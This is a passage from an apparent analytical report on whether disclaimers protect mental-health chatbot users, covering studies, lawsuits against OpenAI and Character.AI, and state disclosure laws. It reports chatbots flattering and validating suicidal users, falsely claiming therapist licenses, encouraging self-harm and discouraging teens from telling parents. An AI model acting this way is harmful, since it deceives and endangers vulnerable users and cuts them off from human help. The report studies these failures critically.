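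The claim that reminders may not work has better support than the claim that they do harm. The basic banner's failure and the growing preference for AI among people who knew they were using it are both consistent with reminders not working. Harm is a reasonable prediction from research on loneliness and attachment, but nobody has shown that a reminder made a user suicidal. The two teenagers' notebooks are weak evidence that reminders do harm, since neither teenager is known to have been responding to one.

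Some users may also need a reminder. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of people who came to believe that a chatbot was sentient and grew distressed about its welfare. Telling them that it is "not human" would not correct that belief, because a sentient machine isn't human either. New York's law requires a reminder that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion", which comes closer to correcting it. That wording would also contradict a companion's declarations of love, so it could be painful to read. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose all reminders, and they want research on how to word them and when to pause them.

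### Six ways a disclosure can fail

The cases and experiments suggest six distinct ways for a disclosure to fail:

- **The user never reads it.** OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm was in its usage policies, which Adam Raine may never have opened.
- **The chatbot contradicts it.** A Character.AI "therapist" gave a tester a plan for coming off antidepressants on a page with two warnings.
- **It appears once, but the relationship lasts for months.** Alice Carrier started by asking ChatGPT about computers and game consoles, a year and a half before it offered to sit in the darkness with her.
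- **It denies a belief the user doesn't hold.** Pierre already knew that Eliza was an AI, and had placed his hopes in it for that reason.
- **It describes an earlier version of the product.** Researchers wrote Tessa's warning about odd replies for a scripted chatbot, before Cass enabled it to compose new ones.
- **The user takes it as part of the fiction.** Sophie Rottenberg, who had created Harry with a prompt, could have treated a notice about his lack of a license as a break in the role-play.

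Some of these failures are fairly easy to fix. A company can move a notice out of its terms of use, repeat it, and review the wording whenever the product changes. This would help with products like Woebot, where *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) found crucial information often buried deep in the product's resources. Contradictions are harder to fix because the company has to change the chatbot's replies as well as the notice. Users who have deliberately set up a fiction may be the hardest to reach because they already know most of what a notice could tell them.

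### One notice and three beliefs

A user may believe that a chatbot is a person, that it is qualified, or that it has a duty of care. A notice that reads "This is an AI and not a real person" can be tested against each of these beliefs.

The notice corrects users who think a human is typing, and the labeling experiments suggest that these users will then value the chatbot's expressions of care less. But few of the people in these cases seem to have made that mistake, and the notice doesn't rule out more unusual beliefs. Juliana Peralta appeared to think that she could enter Hero's reality, and she could have believed this while accepting that he was not a real person in our world.

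A notice that the chatbot is an AI doesn't cover training or licenses, so it doesn't correct the belief that the chatbot is qualified. The word "AI" may even make the chatbot seem more authoritative. Pendse and colleagues describe an interview study in which one user called ChatGPT's advice "pure science", and they cite other research in which people often preferred output they believed came from an algorithm to human judgment. A user like this could take the notice as a reason to trust the chatbot.

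The notice also omits who can read the conversation and what would happen in an emergency. A user may infer that no human is involved and that the conversation is therefore private. In the experiments with randomly assigned partners, participants rated sharing with an AI as more confidential than sharing with a human before their conversations began (d = 0.17), and the difference was larger among those who chose the AI (d = 0.51). They were comparing the AI with a stranger rather than a therapist, so their answer was not unreasonable. But it shows that people can trust a chatbot with secrets partly because they know it is a machine, even though the company behind it may store their messages and let its staff read them.

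### What a better disclosure would need

Therapists usually address these beliefs at the start of treatment, in a step called role induction, which chatbot users mostly miss. As Pendse and colleagues describe it, the therapist explains what kind of help they offer and how the relationship differs from a friendship or romance. The therapist also explains the limits of confidentiality before the client reveals anything sensitive.

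A disclosure for a general-purpose assistant that nobody monitors live could be as short as this: "I am not a licensed therapist. Nobody is watching this conversation, and nobody will come if you are in danger. The company keeps your messages, and its staff may read them later." Other products would need different wording. In *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, psychologists wanted an eating-disorder chatbot to make clear at the start that it was not a crisis service. People who had experienced eating disorders wanted it to disclose that it would alert someone, such as their doctor, if it detected a risk.

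Timing is harder to get right. At sign-up, a statement about therapy seems irrelevant to someone who wants help with homework. In a crisis it is relevant, but Pendse and colleagues cite evidence that people in distress find it harder to take in new information and are more likely to follow advice from an apparent authority. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes one notice at sign-up and another when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support. For Carrier, the second notice might have appeared in early 2024, while she was still getting sensible replies. However, software would have to detect the change, which can be gradual, and users would soon learn to ignore a notice that appeared whenever they complained about a colleague.

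Research on informed consent suggests that a chatbot should also check whether users have understood a disclosure. In Appelbaum's example, a young woman correctly defined random assignment, and the interviewer discovered her misunderstanding only by asking how her own medication would be chosen. Asking users whether the chatbot is an AI could similarly miss a misunderstanding. A better question would be "If you write here tonight that you are in danger, who will contact you?" If someone answers "a counselor", the chatbot could correct this important misunderstanding immediately.

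Even so, the benefit is likely to be modest. In Christopher and Appelbaum's experiment, even a video made to correct the misconception reduced it only somewhat. Those participants were considering hypothetical trials, whereas a chatbot user may be upset and alone. Pendse and colleagues also describe consent in mental health care as a continuing conversation, so one correct answer at the start would not be enough for a relationship that changes over months. Extra steps can also make people more likely to give up on getting help, and some chatbot users have no other source of support.

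None of the experiments described here tested a disclosure like this. The labeling and warning experiments involved single messages or short conversations, and the 28-day study didn't compare notices. The experiments measured trust, empathy and preferences, but not whether people thought a chatbot was licensed or that someone would send help. A companion app could run such a trial by randomly assigning new users to an identity disclosure, a status disclosure or a fuller statement with a question. After a month, it could ask them what they expected to happen if they told the chatbot they were in danger. The trial would have to include distressed users to be informative, and trained people would need to monitor it in case the disclosures harmed some of those users.

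## Whether belief in the chatbot as a caregiver caused the harm

The cases of Mathias Habib and Bowen Wan suggest that a chatbot can contribute to a death even if the user never thought of it as a caregiver. The claim that the conversations did harm, which OpenAI disputes in Adam Raine's case, is therefore separate from the claim that the user's belief about the chatbot did harm. The second claim is harder to show because it depends on what the same person would have done if they had expected less of the chatbot.

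### What the belief could have done

Believing that a chatbot is a caregiver could keep a user from seeking human help. Good evidence of this would be a canceled appointment, or a message saying there was no need to call anyone because ChatGPT was enough. The order of events matters too, since someone may turn to a chatbot after giving up on other people. Sophie Rottenberg kept seeing her therapist but hid her worst thoughts, and she might have hidden them even without the chatbot, Harry. If a user can't afford a therapist, the belief can only have kept them from turning to friends, family or a free helpline.

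Believing that a chatbot is a caregiver could also make its bad advice more persuasive. A chat log would support this if the user rejected advice from a relative but later accepted the same advice from the chatbot, or cited the chatbot's expertise as a reason for following it. An experiment could give people the same poor advice from the same chatbot, telling some that it was trained in therapy and others that it was a general program. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the related question of whether seeing a chatbot as humanlike makes people easier to sway, and found little direct evidence. They cite one study, using a general-knowledge task, in which people's beliefs shifted more if they considered the chatbot intelligent. Considering it conscious was a weaker predictor of the shift. If the same is true of mental health advice, believing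 that a chatbot is qualified is more dangerous than believing that it is a person.

Belief in the chatbot as a caregiver only partly explains Wan's case. She kept questioning the plan, and ChatGPT's repeated reassurances may have done more to weaken her doubts than any authority she attributed to it.

A third possibility is that the belief led the user to report danger to a chatbot that could not act. This requires that the user expected it to act and that a person who received the same message would have done so. It is often plausible that a person would have acted. In most of the deaths described here, no person received the messages. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described trusted contacts and easier access to emergency services as still in development in September 2025, after several of these deaths. Evidence that the user expected action is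 harder to find. A message such as "Are you going to tell someone?" would be strong evidence. Juliana Peralta's repeated disclosures to Hero are weaker evidence, because she may only have wanted a listener.

The belief may also have made no difference. Evidence for this would include a danger that existed before the chatbot, a user who understood the chatbot's limits, and continued attempts to reach other people. Adam Raine's case has some evidence of all three. But a long history of risk doesn't rule out the belief as a cause, since bad advice or a missed warning can do the most harm to people with such a history.

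More than one of these can apply to the same person. A user might keep a secret from a therapist because the chatbot feels like enough, and then follow the chatbot's advice because nobody else can object.

### The deaths to expect anyway

The number of people who died after confiding in ChatGPT says very little about whether it caused any of the deaths, because so many people use it. OpenAI says that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's* (November 2026). The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's users had the same risk as everyone else and ChatGPT had no effect on them, the calculation would be:

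| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected suicides among users in a year | 1.2 billion × 9 ÷ 100,000 | 108,000 |
| Expected suicides in a week | 108,000 ÷ 52 | about 2,100 |
| Users a week whose chats show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 1.2 billion × 0.15% | 1.8 million |

ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. Few are small children, and suicide rates vary a lot between countries. At the US rate of about 14 per 100,000, 168,000 users would die by suicide each year. By either estimate, the number of suicides expected if ChatGPT were harmless is far larger than the six in this report, and it would still be far larger than 60 or 600.

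The last row applies OpenAI's October 2025 estimate to the current number of users, which assumes that the share has not changed. OpenAI also warns that because these conversations are so rare, its system has to accept some false alarms to catch many of the real ones. Even if all 2,100 people had been among the 1.8 million, they would be fewer than one in 800 of that group. Some people will therefore tell ChatGPT that they plan to kill themselves and then do so, whatever it replies. Finding such a conversation on a dead person's phone doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed.

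The same arithmetic doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 1,080 more people would die each year, but those deaths would be spread over many countries and hard to distinguish from normal variation in suicide rates. A 1% reduction in risk would save as many people and be just as hard to detect. A company therefore can't show much by pointing to a flat national suicide rate.

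### What a chat log can show

A chat log preserves the order of events, so it can show who first raised suicide, whether the user replied to a referral, and whether the user later repeated the chatbot's reasoning as their own. A count of referrals would include the crisis line that ChatGPT suggested to Alice Carrier but would not show that ChatGPT then agreed with her objections to it.

Reading whole conversations also matters because replies that look fine separately can do damage together. Chandra and colleagues describe one such pattern in their simulations, which they call the "Empathy-Validation Trap". A user says they feel hopeless, and the chatbot calls the feeling understandable. The user feels heard and discloses something worse, which the chatbot also validates without offering another perspective or suggesting anything to do. By the 12th to 15th turn, the simulated user is more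 hopeless than at the start. Three mental-health practitioners who read such transcripts all found them concerning and rated their severity 3.8 out of 5 on average. Because the users were simulated, the transcripts are better evidence of how chatbots reply than of how real people react.

Dohnány and colleagues propose a more general mechanism, in which the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the model learns to validate what users say. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and becomes more certain. The user's next messages express that certainty, and the model adapts to them because its replies depend on the conversation so far.

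To test this, they ran 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing both the user and the chatbot. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were, and the chatbots had one of six personas, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Since the researchers wrote paranoia into some of the instructions, the result mainly shows that this model goes along with its partner. The result fits Pierre's conversations with Eliza, but it doesn't directly show whether he would have been safer if he had trusted the chatbot less.

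Even a complete chat log leaves out other parts of a user's life, such as a phone call to a friend, and can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. Investigators could learn more by comparing the log with appointment records, messages to other people and a therapist's recollections. If a user stopped answering friends in the same week that they began telling ChatGPT everything, the log and the messages together would support the first route much better than either would alone.

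### Studies of people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at real logs. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. A language model labeled the messages with 28 codes, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 by hand. One participant had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

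On average across participants, the model flagged 36.7% of the chatbot's messages as misrepresenting its abilities. This category is relevant to the duty of care because it includes promises that a chatbot can't be expected to keep, such as keeping information private. But it also includes claims to have performed physical acts, which were common in logs full of romance and mysticism. The label was also unreliable, because human raters confirmed only 5 of the 14 flagged messages they checked. If that proportion held throughout, the real share would be about 13%, though 14 messages are too few to be confident in that estimate. The study supports the claim that chatbots often overstated their abilities to these users, but not that they did so in more than a third of their messages.

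Other results are relevant to the first route. In 17 of the 19 logs, the model flagged at least five messages in which the chatbot claimed to have a connection with the user that other people didn't. The people who checked the model's labels confirmed this one more often, 7 times out of 11. Such messages could draw users away from friends and family, whether they think of the chatbot as a therapist, a lover or a research partner.

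The participants sent 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, all of which two researchers verified. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The 9.9% figure is uncertain because raters confirmed only 3 of the 10 flagged messages of that type in the sample. The 56.4% figure is arguably more worrying for anyone who relies on a chatbot to respond to danger, since a little under half of the disclosures got neither discouragement nor a referral in the next few messages.

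These logs can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are, because the researchers kept only those with signs of delusional thinking, and 81% of the chats whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o. The researchers also didn't code whether a user took the chatbot for a therapist, though the summaries suggest that some users gradually came closer to seeing it that way. One person started with career advice, came to use the chatbot as the main place to work through their thoughts, and eventually planned a wedding with one of its characters.

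*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) has a larger sample but much less detail about each person. It covers 185 reports that people submitted between August 2025 and February 2026 through the website of the Human Line Project, a support group. Ninety-five came from affected users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded the reports.

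| What the reports described | Share of the 185 reports |
|---|---|
| Delusional beliefs | 55.1% |
| Social isolation | 56.8% |
| Relationship breakdown | 33.0% |
| Companionship as a reason for use | 20.0% |
| Creativity or leisure as a reason | 19.5% |
| Emotional support or mental health as a reason | 18.4% |

Four reports described a death by suicide, and 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts. Fewer than one in five reports gave emotional support or mental health as a reason for using the chatbot. The true share may be higher, because the raters could code only what people wrote, and someone who first used a chatbot to write poetry may have come to treat it as something like a counselor. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that most people who come to harm went looking for care.

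The isolation figure fits the first route, but it doesn't show whether the isolation or the chatbot use came first. Companionship was the most common reason for use, so some of these people were probably already lonely. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves, which made relatives more likely to mention it. The frequency of isolation differed by 53.9 percentage points between first-hand and second-hand reports, so it depended heavily on who was describing the person.

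The timing of the harm is more suggestive. Of the 86 reports that dated its start, most placed it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations. A cluster after those changes would suggest that the chatbot's behavior contributed to the harm, not just users' existing problems. But chatbot use was also growing quickly, and press coverage may have led people to connect their troubles with a chatbot. Morrin and colleagues treat their results as an early warning, not as evidence of causation.

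The two studies shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, since Moore and colleagues also recruited through the Human Line Project and some of the same people may be in both. The project's chief executive is also a coauthor of the 2026 report study. More importantly, neither study has a comparison group of similar people who used chatbots just as much but weren't harmed. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether people who were harmed were more likely to have trusted the chatbot.

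### Trust and dependence in a controlled study

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab recruited people before any harm had occurred. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report on what appears to be the same 28-day ChatGPT experiment in which people assigned personal topics came to prefer discussing them with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

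People who trusted ChatGPT more were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, meaning that they felt they needed it and were distressed when separated from it (β = 0.13, where 0 means no association). Those who saw it as a friend were also more dependent and spent less time with other people. But people who thought it could recognize and express concern about their feelings socialized slightly more (β = 0.05). The effect of believing that a chatbot cares may therefore depend on whether it feels like a friend who replaces other people or a source of sympathy that makes it easier to be with them.

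Those results can't show whether trust led to dependence, because the researchers asked about trust only at the end. People may instead have come to trust ChatGPT because they had grown dependent on it. The questions the team registered in advance were about voices and topics, not trust, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

The researchers randomly assigned conversation topics. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those with a free choice of topic, but less dependent on the chatbot. However, the average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for less than 28, compared with the several hours a day alleged in Adam Raine's case. Participants who used it longer each day were lonelier and more dependent, but they chose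 how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

### When chatbots helped

Some chatbots have reduced symptoms in trials. The best known is Therabot, a generative chatbot built for therapy and tested in a randomized trial published in 2025. According to Moore and colleagues' summary, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with Therabot than a comparison group on a waiting list. This is evidence of benefit, though a waiting list is a weak comparison, as it was for Tessa. The result applies to Therabot, not to a Character.AI psychologist or to ChatGPT under the name Harry.

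Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a chatbot trained for mental health. By ten weeks, their symptoms had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations for depression and 0.79 for anxiety. These are large changes, but the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may be the recovery that often follows when people sign up for help at a low point. Despite these averages, 57.2% of participants were in the group that did not respond, while 37.1% improved and 5.7% improved rapidly. The paper lists an affiliation with Slingshot AI, a company in the mental health chatbot business.

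In a smaller study, *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 45 university students to a chatbot that taught skills from dialectical behavior therapy, a general-purpose chatbot or a website. The students kept up with the specialized chatbot in 71.4% of weeks, compared with 42.3% for the general one, and the tone of their messages became more positive. The researchers say that this doesn't establish any clinical benefit. The results hint that people may get more from a chatbot with a definite program than from one that just follows the conversation.

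Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 3% said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Neither these students nor grieving families who blame ChatGPT can know what would have happened without the chatbot, so their testimony deserves similar treatment. Both sources are also selective, because a survey of current users misses the people the product failed most badly and the people it helped don't file lawsuits.

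For many of these users, the realistic alternative was no care at all. Dohnány and colleagues mention long waits for therapy as one reason people turn to chatbots, and in the United States uninsured people ask AI about mental health more often than insured people do. A chatbot that is worse than a therapist may still be better than no care, but it may be worse than no care if it repeatedly agrees with a user that nothing will ever change.

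### Whether the same trust produces the benefit

In ordinary psychotherapy, the quality of the relationship between therapist and client is one of the best predictors of whether treatment works. Something similar may be true of chatbots. In Hull and colleagues' study, participants who reported a stronger working alliance with the chatbot early on had better outcomes later. Some may have felt that alliance because they were already improving. But trust may well have helped too, since a person who trusts the listener is more likely to admit the real problem and try suggested exercises.

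If so, a notice that destroyed users' trust could deprive some of them of the benefit. In the warning-label experiment, stronger labels lowered trust, but the chatbot's influence on people's judgments stayed about the same. A mental-health chatbot with such a label might therefore lose users who would have improved, without protecting the ones who stayed.

Yet a therapeutic alliance does not require a false belief. A user can feel understood, agree on a goal and work toward it while knowing that the chatbot won't alert anyone in an emergency. A trial of fuller disclosures could test whether users still benefit once they know this, if it measured their symptoms as well as their beliefs. Users may benefit from believing that the exercises are worth doing and that it is safe to be honest, while the danger may come from believing that somebody is monitoring them.

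Whether users are wrong to assume that disclosing danger to a chatbot will lead to action depends on the product. In Hull and colleagues' study, the chatbot had automated safeguards, and clinicians confirmed that it escalated concerns appropriately, so a participant who assumed this was at least partly right. Adam Raine would have been wrong to assume the same of ChatGPT in April 2025, even if its replies had been just as sympathetic.

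## What courts, legislatures and companies have done about disclaimers

Courts have so far mostly decided which lawsuits over chatbots can proceed, and have said little about whether a company's disclaimers were adequate. Some state legislatures require certain chatbots to tell users that they are not human, and others forbid companies from offering therapy by chatbot or presenting a chatbot as a licensed professional. Companies have mostly changed who can use their products and how the products respond.

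### What the Garcia ruling decided

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, led to the first major ruling. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, dismissed one of Garcia's claims and let nearly all the others proceed, without deciding whether her allegations were true.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive its characters' messages, as it protects video games and social media. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. But she found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", and she was not prepared to hold that they were "at this stage". The company could have tried again later with better arguments.

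A free-speech group called the analysis "cursory" and urged an immediate appeal, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* The group argues that AI output deserves the same protection as expression created with any other tool. If higher courts agreed, states could also find it harder to defend laws on what chatbots may say.

Conway held that Character.AI is a product as far as Garcia's claims concern defects in the app, such as missing age checks and characters with human mannerisms, but not as far as they concern the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Later summaries tend to omit this distinction. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open.

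Three other parts of the order bear more directly on disclaimers:

- **Duty.** A hospital takes on a duty to prevent suicide when it has custody of a patient, and Conway found no authority for extending that duty to Character Technologies. She relied instead on the ordinary rule that whoever creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, must take precautions. A company can therefore owe users a duty without being their caregiver, and a notice that a character is not a therapist wouldn't remove it.
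- **Warnings.** In Florida, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the person didn't read the warning that existed or already knew of the danger. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks, and Conway found this sufficient. The missing warning was therefore one to a parent, who could have acted on it even if her son would not have.
- **Deception.** Conway accepted that characters who insist they are real people, or who pose as mental-health professionals, could be deceptive. But she noted that Garcia "never specifically alleges" that her son believed the therapist characters were licensed. The claim survived because Garcia did allege that he believed the characters were real.

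The rule on warnings could be a problem in Austin Gordon's case. His mother sued in California, where the details of the rule may differ, but any court would have to ask what he could have learned from a warning that he didn't already suspect.

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered whether "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" was an adequate warning to a 14-year-old. Conway's order doesn't bind other courts, although lawyers on both sides of the cases against OpenAI now cite it when arguing over whether a chatbot is a product.

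### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

Most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT are now before one judge. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them, including those of the Raines, Cedric Lacey and Gordon's mother. The proceeding, known as JCCP 5431, lets a single judge handle the questions the cases share, while each family keeps its own lawsuit. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases until they had a trial judge and did not decide who was right.

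The proceeding has grown quickly. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen lawsuits by late July, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On December 1, Focal News counted 33 lawsuits and described the central question, whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, as unresolved.

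Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and this strict standard wouldn't apply to a service. The families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that OpenAI was careless.

Recent cases against social media companies may help the families. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of what other people posted, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot because OpenAI trained the model that writes the messages. Sycophancy, for example, is part of the design, but users encounter it only in what the messages say.

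All eight lawsuits in the original petition claim that OpenAI failed to warn users. The petition argues that ChatGPT's humanlike design can lead people to treat it as "equivalent to human therapists" or close friends, and that this confusion can worsen mental illness. The confusion it describes is essentially the therapeutic misconception, which the petition presents as a danger that OpenAI should have disclosed.

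To win on that claim, a family would generally have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger, and that an adequate warning would have made a difference. The second point could be hard to prove, because OpenAI could cite the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues to argue that a warning would have changed nothing. But the families could cite the same results to argue that warnings were never enough and OpenAI should have made ChatGPT less sycophantic.

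The content of the warning also matters. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let a lawsuit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg proceed alongside the coordinated cases. Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). Seeborg decided only that the federal case did not have to wait for a state case over the mother's death. He explained that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew of, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports. By that reasoning, a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would not count as a warning about emotional dependence.

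Causation will probably be the hardest issue for the families, as it is for researchers. John Wihbey, a media professor at Northeastern University, says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* that it is "not that easy to prove" how a particular technology harmed a particular person. He doubts these cases will reshape the industry as the tobacco settlements did.

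### "Not a psychotherapist" as a defense

In November 2026, OpenAI made what amounts to a status disclosure in court. The company faces 41 lawsuits over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The plaintiffs say it should have alerted the police in 2025, when its safety system flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities.

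One plaintiff argued that OpenAI had a psychotherapist's duty to protect other people from a dangerous client. OpenAI and Sam Altman replied that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, so the duty doesn't apply, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI also says it had concluded that the account did not meet its threshold for notifying the police.

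OpenAI is right that it has no license. But a user who tells ChatGPT about a plan to hurt themselves or someone else may expect it to respond as a therapist would, and OpenAI confirms in its filing that it doesn't accept the legal duty behind that expectation. A user would learn much more from that position than from a notice that ChatGPT is an AI. The court may still find a duty on other grounds, such as the foreseeable risk that Conway relied on. On December 17, it is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to Canada.

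In May 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on combining drugs in language that mimicked a doctor's. OpenAI told reporters, much as it had about Rottenberg and Wan, that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

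Nelson's parents also cite a California law that bars AI companies from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Such a law would also matter for characters like Emilie, because the company could not avoid liability by saying that the model made up the license number by itself.

### The states' suits over claims of safety

State governments have sued OpenAI mainly over reassurances they say were false. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without good grounds, especially to parents, that its products were safe. The states also object to claims that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable".

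Besides what ChatGPT tells users about itself, the alleged reassurances include the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, OpenAI's nonprofit status and its pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The states say OpenAI did not fulfill that pledge. A parent might reasonably have read the 12+ rating as a judgment about the conversations their child would have. J.F.'s parents similarly relied on Character.AI's rating when they set up his phone.

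Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. The Raines say it did something similar to their son.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over similar concerns, relying on product liability and failure to warn. The two kinds of claim complement each other, because a company that tells parents its product is safe also makes it harder for them to recognize the danger.

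Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, reports that the eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that the allegations may all predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Even if it is, that wouldn't show whether OpenAI's earlier claims were true.

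### Laws that require a notice and laws that forbid a claim

Six state laws passed in 2025 show the main approaches. Three require certain chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and the other three restrict who can offer therapy or what a company can claim about its chatbot.

| Law | What it covers | Main rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship, remember users and ask about their feelings | Notice that the companion is not human, at the start and at least every three hours; a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
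| California SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | Notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human; reminders every three hours for known minors; a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Utah HB 452 | Generative chatbots that a reasonable person would expect to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition | Notice that the chatbot is an AI before first use, after a week away and whenever the user asks | State consumer agency; up to $2,500 per violation |
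| Illinois's therapy act | Anyone who offers therapy to the public | Only licensed professionals can provide therapy, and they cannot have an AI conduct it | State licensing department; up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 | AI providers | No claim that a system can provide professional mental health care or is a therapist; no system specifically programmed to provide such care | State health department; up to $15,000 per violation |
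| California AB 489 | Companies that develop or deploy AI | No titles or phrases implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice | Professional licensing boards |

The notices that the three laws require disclose only that the chatbot is an AI. None of the laws requires a chatbot to say that it is unlicensed, that nobody is watching the conversation or that nobody will come in an emergency. Identity disclosures of this kind had no detectable effect in the warning-label experiment, and most of the people in these cases didn't need them.

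Utah requires a chatbot to answer honestly whenever a user asks whether it is an AI. This timing is good because users have some doubt when they ask. But the law's wording is too narrow, and extending it to questions about licenses and privacy would address the false answers that testers got from Character.AI's therapist characters.

The suicide protocols in New York and California go further than the notices because they require a company to act when a user is in danger. The action they specify is a referral to a crisis service. Neither law requires the company to contact a parent or have a person read the conversation. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many referrals they made. Like OpenAI's count of referrals in the Raine case, these totals will show little by themselves.

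### Which cases the laws would have reached

The New York and California companion laws apply most clearly to companion characters such as Dany, Hero and Eliza. The laws' suicide protocols would probably have mattered more than their notices that the chatbot isn't human, since Pierre, Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta all reportedly wrote about suicide. California's law also requires companies to try to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide.

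**Characters that claim a license** fit Nevada's law and California's AB 489 best, although a company could still dispute that either applies. AB 489 forbids implying that a licensed human is giving the advice, and Character Technologies could reply that it tells users in a notice that no human is involved. Nevada's law avoids this problem by forbidding companies to present the AI itself as a therapist or psychiatrist. But it covers only statements that a company makes or knowingly causes its system to make, and users write the characters' descriptions. After years of published tests, Character Technologies would have trouble claiming that it didn't know what such characters say.

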